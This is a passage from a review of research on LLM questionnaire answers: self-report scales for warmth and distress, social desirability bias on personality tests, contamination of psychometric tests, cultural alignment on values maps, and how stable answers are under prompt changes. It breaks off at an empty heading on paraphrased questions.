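A follow-up paper, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), splits the axis in two and introduces a 24-item scale for each part. One scale covers a warm inner life, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy" and "I know clearly what gives my life meaning". The other covers distress and other claims that assistants learn to deny, such as "Small setbacks can feel like disasters to me", "I tend to be lazy" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Scores run from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), with reverse-keyed items flipped.

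The researchers tested the scales on 41 of the original models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Distress and disowned claims | Warm inner life |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both reject nearly all the distress items, but only Gemini's answers describe a rich and happy inner life. A single axis would not show this difference.

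The scores also reflect more than the wording of particular items. Each item had three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and a new statement about the same quality. Across versions, scores on the same scale had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales. Eight months after the first study, the original items ranked the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation for single items was much lower, at 0.56, which is why the scales need 24 of them.

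However, the order of the models changed with the framing. When each model was prompted to answer about whatever in its own workings came closest to the state in question, the distress scores correlated at only 0.60 with those from the neutral prompt, and the warmth scores at 0.43. The stable quantity is therefore how a model describes itself when the prompt doesn't specify what kind of respondent it is.

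The models with the lowest distress scores agreed with distress items at an average of 0.19 under the neutral prompt and 0.47 when imitating a person. For the models with the highest scores, the average rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. These models seem to have already been answering as a typical person would under the neutral prompt.

### Before and after post-training

To find out where these differences come from, Plisiecki and colleagues gave the 48 items to 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations. They could score 183 of them, since the others gave too few usable answers. The sample included 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training.

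Scores for a warm inner life rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, which is 1.2 points on a 7-point rating scale. The average rose for each of the 11 organisations. These results are the most direct evidence for the view because they compare each model with its own earlier version.

Post-training had no uniform effect on distress and disowned claims. The average score rose by only 0.04, while individual changes ranged from −0.39 to +0.41. Model size mattered more. The correlation between size and the distress score was slightly positive among base models (0.11) but negative among post-trained models (−0.42), so larger assistants tended to disown more. The pattern also appeared within most model series of a single generation, so it is unlikely that larger models scored lower just because they were newer. The researchers suggest the pattern arises because companies set stricter limits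 on what their most capable models may claim about themselves. They found the link with size while exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, so it needs to be confirmed on other models.

The distress score of one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters, fell sharply with post-training, from 0.47 to 0.08. The model had answered the distress items about the same for itself and for a typical person, but after post-training it agreed with them much more when answering for the person. In OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish intermediate stages of training, most of the large changes in distress scores came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example conversations. Later training on preferences only refined them.

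Base models don't handle the chat format, so the researchers had to give them a plain prompt and limit their replies to a number from the scale, while the post-trained models answered as chatbots. The rise of 0.20 therefore combines the effects of training and format. The base models' answers were also less consistent, and their median warmth score was 0.47, close to the 0.5 that random answers would give. Many base models may have had no settled self-description before post-training gave them one.

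The scores on the two scales together fit a particular assistant character better than they fit factual correctness. A more sceptical explanation, that larger assistants are just more accurate, could explain the distress scores, because a language model has no heart and should disagree that its heart pounds. But accuracy can't explain the other scale. Post-training raised agreement with statements about imagining oneself as a main character while watching films, or enjoying having lots of people around, and a language model doesn't do these things.

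### How much of this is agreement with anything

Acquiescence complicates both results. Plisiecki and colleagues measured it by how strongly models agreed with both statements in each of two contradictory pairs, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". This index correlated with the distress scale at 0.44 to 0.64 across the three versions of the questionnaire. In the first study's data, the correlation was 0.89, because nearly all the items that best represented the distress dimension were forward-keyed.

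The new scales contain some reverse-keyed items, but only 4 out of 24 each, which is too few to cancel a bias $b$ towards agreement:

$$\text{score}=\theta+\frac{20-4}{24}\,b=\theta+\tfrac23\,b$$

Two-thirds of the bias thus ends up in the score on both scales. This helps explain why the two scales correlated at 0.36 across the 183 models and the correlation fell to 0.03 once the researchers adjusted for the acquiescence index.

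Acquiescence also affects the rise in warmth. If post-training had only made models more likely to agree with any statement, both scales would have risen equally, but one rose by 0.20 and the other by 0.04. Greater acquiescence may still account for some of the 0.20. After post-training, models agreed more with all six kinds of distress item, by 0.09 to 0.20, yet their score on the reverse-keyed items about calm and self-control fell by 0.22, which apparently means they agreed more with those too. Greater acquiescence together with a small real fall in distress claims would produce this pattern. The link between size and distress remained after the researchers adjusted for refusals and acquiescence, but an index built on four statements can only partly correct for acquiescence.

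### Better answers in longer questionnaires

An assistant that learned to describe itself favourably would show social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. On a Big Five questionnaire, this bias would raise scores on every trait except neuroticism, which it would lower. Meyer and colleagues argue that the bias they measured is not social desirability bias.

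Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that this bias grew with the number of items in a prompt. They gave eight models, all now several generations old, a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. The table shows GPT-4's scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

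| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its scores were fairly close to the middle of the scale on most traits. When it answered 20 at a time, its answers described an organised, friendly and calm person. Going from one item to ten shifted Llama 3's scores almost as much as GPT-4's, but Llama 2's by only 0.12 points. Newer and larger models generally shifted more.

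The researchers think the models recognised that they were taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could name the kind of survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. When the prompt contained only one item, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five items. Rewording the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

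Reverse-coding had a larger effect. When Salecha and colleagues rewrote every item so that agreement counted against the trait, GPT-4's average shift fell from about 0.8 points to just under 0.4. The scores still moved in the desirable direction, which suggests that acquiescence is not the whole explanation. If longer prompts had merely made GPT-4 agree more, the rewritten test would have lowered its scores for extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The reason the shift shrank is less clear, because the rewritten items contained negations, which may have affected the answers in other ways.

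In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Aadesh Salecha compared the effect to meeting an average person who, after five questions, jumps to the 90th percentile for extraversion. GPT-4's shift was a little smaller, at 0.89 standard deviations, which would take an average person to about the 81st percentile. Salecha's co-author Johannes Eichstaedt suspects that models picked up the pattern from human text and that training on human feedback reinforced it, although nobody trained them to answer personality surveys this way.

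The result counts against a simple version of the self-description view, because a fixed self-description should not depend on how many questions share a prompt. Plisiecki and colleagues found high stability when they asked every item in a separate conversation, but a model might describe itself differently if it saw all 48 at once. The single-item scores are also hard to interpret, since a score near 3 could be a modest self-description, or it could mean that GPT-4 made no claim about itself until the other items suggested a respondent to play.

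The favourable profile persisted in newer models. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) tested GPT-5 with the Big Five Inventory 20 times. GPT-5's average conscientiousness was 4.69, against 3.55 in a human sample, and its neuroticism was 2.11, against 3.04. It also scored higher than people on openness and agreeableness, but its extraversion was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18 and lower than GPT-3.5's 3.78. This ordinary extraversion score suggests that GPT-5's profile reflects a more specific character than "as desirable as possible".

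### Asking for honest answers or a good impression

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on job applicants, in which people take the same test twice, once honestly and once trying to look good. They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, under one instruction to be as honest as possible and another to give "a really good impression".

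They expressed the effect on each trait as the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts:

$$d_z=\frac{\text{mean}(\theta_{\text{fake}}-\theta_{\text{honest}})}{\text{SD}(\theta_{\text{fake}}-\theta_{\text{honest}})}$$

The sign is reversed for neuroticism, so positive values always mean a better impression. A modest shift counts as large on this measure if it is nearly the same for every invented person. With ordinary ratings, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and most had average effects above 0.5, which the researchers advise avoiding.

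They then presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs and asked which statement described the person better. To pair statements that were about equally desirable, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each one from 1 to 9. The ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18. For example, "Respect others" was paired with "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00, and "Cut others to pieces" with "Dislike myself", both rated about 1. On a separate list of adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

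The matched pairs reduced the effect in every model, typically to below 0.5 and often to near zero. The pairs recovered the invented people's true profiles somewhat less well than ordinary ratings did, though the correlation was still at least 0.5 for most models. Part of this loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

Almost all the information in matched pairs is about a respondent's relative strengths, which is a further limit that matters for this view. For example, one respondent might be average on all five traits and another equally far above average, in the desirable direction, on all five. If a pair sets a statement about respecting others against one about staying calm, the second respondent does both more than the first, but neither statement stands out, so both respondents choose the middle of the scale. The format therefore hides an exaggerated overall profile, but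 it would hide a truly excellent one nearly as well.

The models in the experiment were also playing assigned characters, and a prompt told those characters to look good. Okada and colleagues show that current models can do this on ordinary rating scales. They don't show how much a model's answers are biased in its own favor without an assigned character or such an instruction.

### How much models know about the tests

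If models have memorised a questionnaire and its scoring rules, their answers might reflect text about it in their training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a test of moral foundations, and a test of "dark" traits such as narcissism. They did not include the IPIP-NEO or the World Values Survey.

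| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing keyword | 41% correct | 79% correct |
| Name the trait or value an item measures (1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Give the score for each answer option | off by 0.33 points | off by 0.02 |
| Choose the answer that earns a requested score | off by 0.44 points | off by 0.11 |

Models were poor at reciting items word for word. When asked for an item by its number, they usually paraphrased, invented something or refused. Filling in missing keywords is better evidence of memory, at least for short items. If "reserved" is missing from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", a model can't infer it from the rest of the sentence. The longer descriptions in the Portrait Values Questionnaire give more context, which may be why models did better on them (59% correct, against 36% for the Big Five Inventory).

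The other tasks depend much less on memory. The prompts contained the full item and named the traits, so a reader who had never seen the test could work out that an item about talkativeness belongs to extraversion. The prompt that asked the model to choose an answer also named the trait and reminded the model to apply reverse-coding. These results show that models understand how such tests work, but are weaker evidence that the tests were in the training data.

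Han and colleagues show how easily some models can produce a chosen profile. On a five-point scale with targets of 1, 3 and 5, a model that always answered 3 would be off by 1.33 points on average. On the Big Five Inventory, all three versions of GPT-5 hit every target, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was off by 1.09 points. But they did not test whether models use this ability when nobody requests a score, so its effect on ordinary answers is unknown.

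### Recognising a test and having the trait

Someone can know what a test measures and still answer it truthfully. A psychologist who has given the Big Five Inventory a hundred times can be an anxious person and report it correctly. Recognising the test is a problem only if it changes the answers, as it seems to have done for GPT-4.

Rewording a questionnaire is not enough to stop a model from recognising it. Salecha and colleagues got the same bias with paraphrased items, so the models must have recognised the kind of question, not just familiar sentences. Plisiecki and colleagues wrote new statements, so memorised sentences cannot be the source of their two scales, but any reader can tell that a statement about small setbacks feeling like disasters is about emotional stability. It may be impossible to hide the purpose of a direct question about the self from a model that understands language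 well.

A more promising approach is to keep the question the same and vary whether the model recognizes it as part of a test. Salecha's group did this by telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a Big Five survey. Comparing the answers with and without this label shows how much the label changes them, but not which answer is closer to the truth. The model may also recognize an unlabelled question as a test.

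Researchers could also test this view by training otherwise identical models to claim or deny anxiety in example conversations. If the questionnaire scores changed while the models' other behaviour stayed the same, the scores would reflect only how the models describe themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues propose controlled training experiments of this kind. Their later study comes close by comparing models before and after ordinary post-training, but that training changes far more than a model's statements about itself.

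The best objection to this view is that an answer can come from training and still be accurate. People learn to describe themselves from parents, teachers and friends, and psychologists don't reject their answers for that reason. Post-training that teaches an assistant to call itself patient may also make it patient with users, which would make the description correct. Researchers can check answers about patience or orderliness against what the model does, but they have no agreed record for checking an item like "My emotions often feel overwhelming". Plisiecki and colleagues recommend using their inventory only to audit how models present themselves.

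## The view that answers show whose values a model shares

Supporters of the fourth view of questionnaire scores ask which human populations give answers similar to a model's default answers, the ones it gives without a persona instruction. They leave open what a model is. They focus on its answers for a practical reason, which is that a chatbot's reply to a question such as whether abortion is ever justified may influence the person who asked, whether or not the model has a personality.

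Santurkar and colleagues argue that this matters because questions of opinion have no correct answer that developers could train a model to give, so any reply will be closer to some people's opinions than to others'. They think models reflect the people who shaped them, from those who write web pages to the workers who rate replies, rather than having opinions of their own. They also warn against treating a close match as a goal, because no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and matching the views of racists would be undesirable.

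### American polls and global surveys

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Every group's answers were closer to the public's than any model's were. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

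Training on human feedback changed which groups the models resembled. The table gives alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match, for an OpenAI base model and a later model trained on feedback.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
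| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Of these ideological and income groups, text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and people with high incomes, but the base model was closer to both. Text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option (it approved of Joe Biden 99% of the time), and no large group of people agrees that much. The base model's better scores may be partly due to its evenly spread answers, as the census study suggests. The resemblance to liberals also varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives.

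Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, with 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. They gave the questions to one of Anthropic's models, and its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Even the countries whose answers were most similar to the model's could differ greatly from it on a given question. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

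### Similarity and distance from the United States

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected to reports that language models answer like "humans", because psychologists have found large differences between human populations. They suspected that the models resemble people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. To test this, they had OpenAI's GPT answer each World Values Survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The cleaned data had 262 variables.

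GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

The researchers then correlated each nation's average answers with GPT's across all the variables. They compared this similarity with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation in similarity.

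National wealth and development predicted similarity to GPT at least as well. The correlation was 0.85 for both income per person and the United Nations' index of human development, and 0.69 for the share of people who use the internet. These measures rise and fall together across countries, so the data can't show which of them matters. GPT was also an outlier from all the nations on two of the main dimensions of the data, so even the countries most similar to it were not always very similar.

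### How a model gets a place on the map

Comparing answers to hundreds of questions produces long lists of similarities. The Inglehart–Welzel map instead places a model at a single point, but it relies on only ten survey items. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which the team later extended to models up to GPT-4o.

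1. They collected the answers of 393,536 people in 112 countries to the ten items, from World Values Survey and European Values Study waves between 2005 and 2022. They standardised each item by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. A principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, reduced the items to two weighted combinations, one for each axis of the map.
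3. They rescaled each person's two scores to fit the published map and averaged them by country. Five countries dropped out because they lacked valid answers to at least one item.
4. They asked each model the same ten questions, standardised its answers with the human means and standard deviations, and applied the same weights and rescaling.

If $a_j$ is the model's answer to item $j$, $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the human mean and standard deviation, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the model's position on the self-expression axis is

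$$x=1.81\sum_{j=1}^{10}w_j\,\frac{a_j-\mu_j}{s_j}+0.38$$

A single answer can change a model's position considerably. Suppose people's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable average 4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and the item has a weight of 0.25. A model that answers 10 is two standard deviations above the mean, which moves it 1.81 × 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.9 units towards self-expression. That is more than a fifth of the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan, the country furthest from it.

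The two components explain 39% of the variation between individuals, against more than 70% of the differences between countries.

All five OpenAI models scored towards the self-expression end. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. The models varied more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend from older to newer models.

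Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being", or used a variant such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged over ten such wordings. These wordings name no country, but the result still has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have given its own default answers, or it may have tried to predict those of an average human and described someone from northern Europe instead.

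Atari and colleagues had tested the second possibility in another way. They asked GPT 1,100 times to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working, as people in WEIRD societies tend to. People elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. So at least some of the tilt is in how GPT describes people in general.

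### Newer models on the map

In the summer of 2026 The Economist placed 25 frontier models on the map, in a chart titled "Godless hippies". As the investor Tunguz (2026) describes it, most of the models are in the self-expression half, with a cluster in its secular part, far from most countries' populations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash are close together at the extreme of self-expression. xAI's Grok is more traditional and sits away from the other models.

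Even so, the models are spread widely, and knowing who developed a model does little to help predict its position. OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have almost the same position, while R1 and DeepSeek's later V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, published in August, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) also found that models lean in the same direction but differ widely. They tested twelve models, most of them small and open, with prompts like those of Tao and colleagues. They could place ten, all in the self-expression half. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride. The table gives seven of the positions.

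| Model | Developer's country | Survival (low) to self-expression (high) | Traditional (low) to secular (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

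GPT-4o is about 0.5 units from the Chinese model Yi but 3.1 from the smaller version of GPT-4o. The two Qwen models, from the same company and generation, are 4.8 units apart, further than GPT-4o is from Jordan. Unstable answers probably don't explain that gap, because changing the tone of the prompt moved no model by more than 2.4 units and hardly moved the smaller Qwen.

Models don't seem to favour their home countries when they answer as other people, either. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer as people of various ages and education levels in each of the three countries. None did best on its own country, and the worst match of all was between the Chinese model and the Chinese. They also summarise a study of seven models and 64 countries, in which the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland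 were the best matched and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh the worst. Models resemble Chile in this study and Uruguay in the earlier results, so "English-speaking" is too narrow a description of the countries they resemble.

### Which Europeans the newest models resemble

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested more recent commercial models than Nguyen and Ahmad did, and compared them with individuals instead of country averages. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, questions from the European Social Survey 20 times each, without assigning them a persona. They took each model's most frequent answer and measured how close it was to the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

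On average, the models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the whole sample, people with more education and more comfortable incomes were closer to the models, and religious people were further away. Muslims had the lowest average match of any social group. The gap between people living comfortably and those in the greatest financial difficulty was about 0.04, less than half the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians.

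Where someone lives matters beyond their education, income, religion and other measured characteristics. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of these characteristics, and the differences between countries barely shrank. Sweden therefore doesn't seem to do better only because it has more educated and prosperous people. How much country matters depends on the questions, however. For most of the models, country explained far less of the variation when the researchers used only the 21 items on basic personal values.

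The comparison between groups is more informative than the ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

### Languages with few websites

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, investigated why models match some countries better than others. They asked GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o the same 94 World Values Survey questions for each of 21 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili. They asked each question in the local language and told the model to answer as a citizen of the country. The results therefore show how well a model can imitate a population, not how it answers by default.

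They counted an answer as an error if it was at least 50% above or below the country's average. They then compared each pair's error rate with the logarithm of the number of websites in the language. English accounts for about 50% of websites and Swahili for 0.0015%. The number of websites explained 72% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest resources as for those with the most.

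Three features of the design make the link less certain. The researchers left out Mandarin, which has many more websites than Swahili but an unusually high error rate. Including it would probably have weakened the correlation. Their definition of an error is also stricter where a country's average is low. If people average 2 out of 10, an answer of 3 is an error, but if they average 8, an answer of 5 is not. Countries where nearly everyone rejects abortion or divorce could have more errors for this reason alone. Finally, a model that reads Hausa or Shona poorly may misunderstand the question even if it knows a lot about Nigeria or Zimbabwe.

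GPT-4o narrowed the gap between languages, partly because its errors on some widely used languages increased. A later study, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), had models answer for particular countries in particular survey waves and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The answers were accurate about differences between countries but unreliable about how countries change over time.

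### Evidence about the cause

Atari and colleagues consider training data from WEIRD populations the "most likely" cause of the resemblance, but they did not vary the data to test this. Tao and colleagues suggest that the English prompts or the values of American developers could also be the cause. They describe their explanation of the differences between models as speculation.

Some evidence does suggest that these values come from the text that base models learn from. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examined an early model before developers added extensive fine-tuning and safety training. The model tended to replace the values in the texts it was given with others, in culturally predictable ways. The correlation that Kazemi and colleagues found also fits this explanation, but countries whose languages have few websites also tend to be poor, and wealth is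 associated with many other differences in values.

Wightman and colleagues found that the people who spend the most time online matched the models well, but so did those who spend the least. This fits less neatly with the idea that models mainly reflect the people who write on the internet, because then the heaviest users should match best. However, hours online are a poor guide to who writes the pages that end up in training data.

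Nguyen and Ahmad go further and argue that the tilt towards self-expression may come from the survey procedure as much as from training data. They point out that models trained heavily on Chinese text did not move towards China, and a model trained for Arabic speakers did not move towards Arab countries. This argument is weak as it stands, because the Arabic model had no valid position after refusing a question, and all the questions were in English. A Chinese model could well have learned how to answer English questions from English text.

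The evidence on later training is better, because researchers can change that training and observe the result. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through the stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations set the models' values. Later training on people's preferences between replies usually changed those values little, because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets expressed similar values. When the researchers built datasets in which the two sets of replies expressed sharply different values, preference training did override the earlier values.

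This may explain why Durmus and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. It also suggests caution about the similarity Santurkar and colleagues noticed between the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models and the workers OpenAI had reported using, who were mostly young and college-educated. The workers behind the deployed models are not publicly known, and example conversations may have mattered more than ratings.

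Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model on fewer than 1,200 examples for the five groups it imitated worst, and its mismatch fell by 16.8%. The groups it matched worst then shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. This shows that training data can change which people a model resembles, but not which data produced the tilt in commercial models.

### Evidence about effects on users

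Tao and colleagues worry that people who write with a model's help may express more trust in others, or more support for gender equality, than they otherwise would. This would happen only if the tendencies in the model's survey answers also appeared in ordinary use. Santurkar and colleagues treat whether they do as an open question, and Tao and colleagues caution that survey answers may not predict everyday conversations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses practical scenarios instead of survey items, which is closer to ordinary use. The models it tested favoured individualist answers even for users from collectivist societies, where people give more weight to family and community.

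The text also has to influence the people who read it or write with it. Tao and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who had people write with an opinionated language model. The model affected the opinions people expressed and, at least in the short term, what they believed. This is direct evidence that a model can shift its users' views, but a model that pushes an opinion is a stronger influence than one whose default answers resemble those of Finns. The studies that compare models with national populations did not measure users' values, so they cannot show whether years of ordinary use would bring the values of people in Jordan or Ethiopia closer to those the models express.

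## Whether answers survive changes of wording and order

Anyone who reads a model's questionnaire answers as its personality, its self-description or the values it shares with a population assumes that the model would answer much the same if the questions were presented slightly differently. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing the wording and order of the questions, the order and labels of the answer options, the number of points on the scale, and whether the model has to pick an option.

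Some of these changes can reasonably alter an answer. Adding a middle option gives the respondent a new choice, while reversing a scale leaves the question the same. People's answers are not perfectly stable either. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reviews research on how people react to such changes, and the last column of the table draws mostly on that review.

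| Change | What a stable respondent would do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Give the same answer | React somewhat to wording, but hardly to typing errors |
| Options in reverse order | Give the same answer | Favour early options when reading and late ones when listening |
| New labels, such as letters for numbers | Give the same answer | Read the text of the option, so its letter should matter little |
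| Middle option added or removed | Stay on the same side, or move to or from the middle | Tend to choose the middle if there is one |
| Questions in another order | Give the same answer, unless an earlier question is relevant | Sometimes shift by several percentage points |
| Free text instead of a forced choice | Take a position that fits the option chosen | Avoid some response effects and show others |

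A model's sensitivity to wording and order is a problem if it is much greater than people's, or great enough to overturn the conclusion a researcher draws from the answers.

### Reversed scales and differences between countries

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether changing the format could overturn a comparison between countries. They gave 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all now several generations old. Each question had four ordered options and human answers from 15 countries.

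The researchers listed the options in both orders, so that 1 meant "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. They also varied whether the prompt asked for the number alone or the full text of the option. They set the temperature to 0 and averaged three runs, so random sampling explains little of what they found.

All five models' answers changed significantly. To judge the size of the changes, Khan and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Neighbouring options on a four-point question are 0.33 apart on this scale, so a model shifts by about 0.11 if it moves one step in the same direction on a third of the questions. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries, so a model could resemble one country with the options in one order and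 a different country with the options reversed.

However, the benchmark describes how countries differ, and the researchers did not give both versions to any people. Their result is therefore good evidence against using a single format to rank countries by similarity, but weaker evidence that models are less stable than people.

### Job applications, scale points and a missing middle

Khan and colleagues then looked for instability in a more practical task, rating cover letters. They had GPT-4o rewrite real letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, for each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the resulting 600 pairs under varying conditions.

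Average ratings differed slightly between scales of four, five and six points, with a standard deviation across the three scales of 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the dimension. Telling the model to rate as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had a larger effect, with standard deviations of up to 0.37. Requiring two or three sentences of reasons before the rating had an effect, by a related measure, of 0.77 on long-term versus short-term orientation but only 0.02 on attitudes to unequal power.

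Some of this instability may be a reasonable response to different information. The researchers chose three roles that they thought should not change anyone's opinion of a letter, but only the hiring manager's prompt mentioned "an organization focused on improvement and progress". A manager in such an organisation has a sensible reason to prefer an applicant who thinks long term, and the roles differed most on long-term orientation.

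Khan and colleagues' last experiment shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on whether the scale has a neutral option. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons for 11 countries, using averages instead of the original statistical method. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

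GPT-4o may still have had some preference, just as a person who leans slightly towards one of two candidates may tick "no preference" when a form allows it. But a study that offers only two options can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, and Mazeika and colleagues had called the differences "deeply ingrained biases".

### From a few questions to a whole culture

Researchers often ask about a few subjects and then describe a model as aligned with a culture in general. Khan and colleagues tested whether some cultural dimensions predict the others. They divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as a person from each of its 13 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every subset of the dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed.

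With only a few dimensions, the agreement was close to chance. With more, it rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups. Some of this rise was inevitable because a larger subset shares more dimensions with the full set. The researchers found much the same pattern in the human data, which is a reason to distrust short questionnaires about culture whether people or models answer them. A country's individualism is a poor predictor of its tolerance of uncertainty, and this is also true when a model imitates that country.

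They also tried to get the models to answer the 180 opinion questions like people from each of 15 countries. One prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the country. The other came from software that searches for effective prompts, and it included example questions with the human answers. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the distance between two countries with the simple prompt and 1.94 times with the optimised one. So even with the better prompt, a country's answers were closer on average to another country's than to those of a model imitating its people.

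The comparison is a stricter test than it appears. Each country's figure for a question is an average of many people's answers, and these averages lie close together, often between two options. A model that chooses one option per question will be some distance from any country's average, as would a real inhabitant. The fall from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that much of the failure is due to the wording of the instruction.

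### Paraphrased questions

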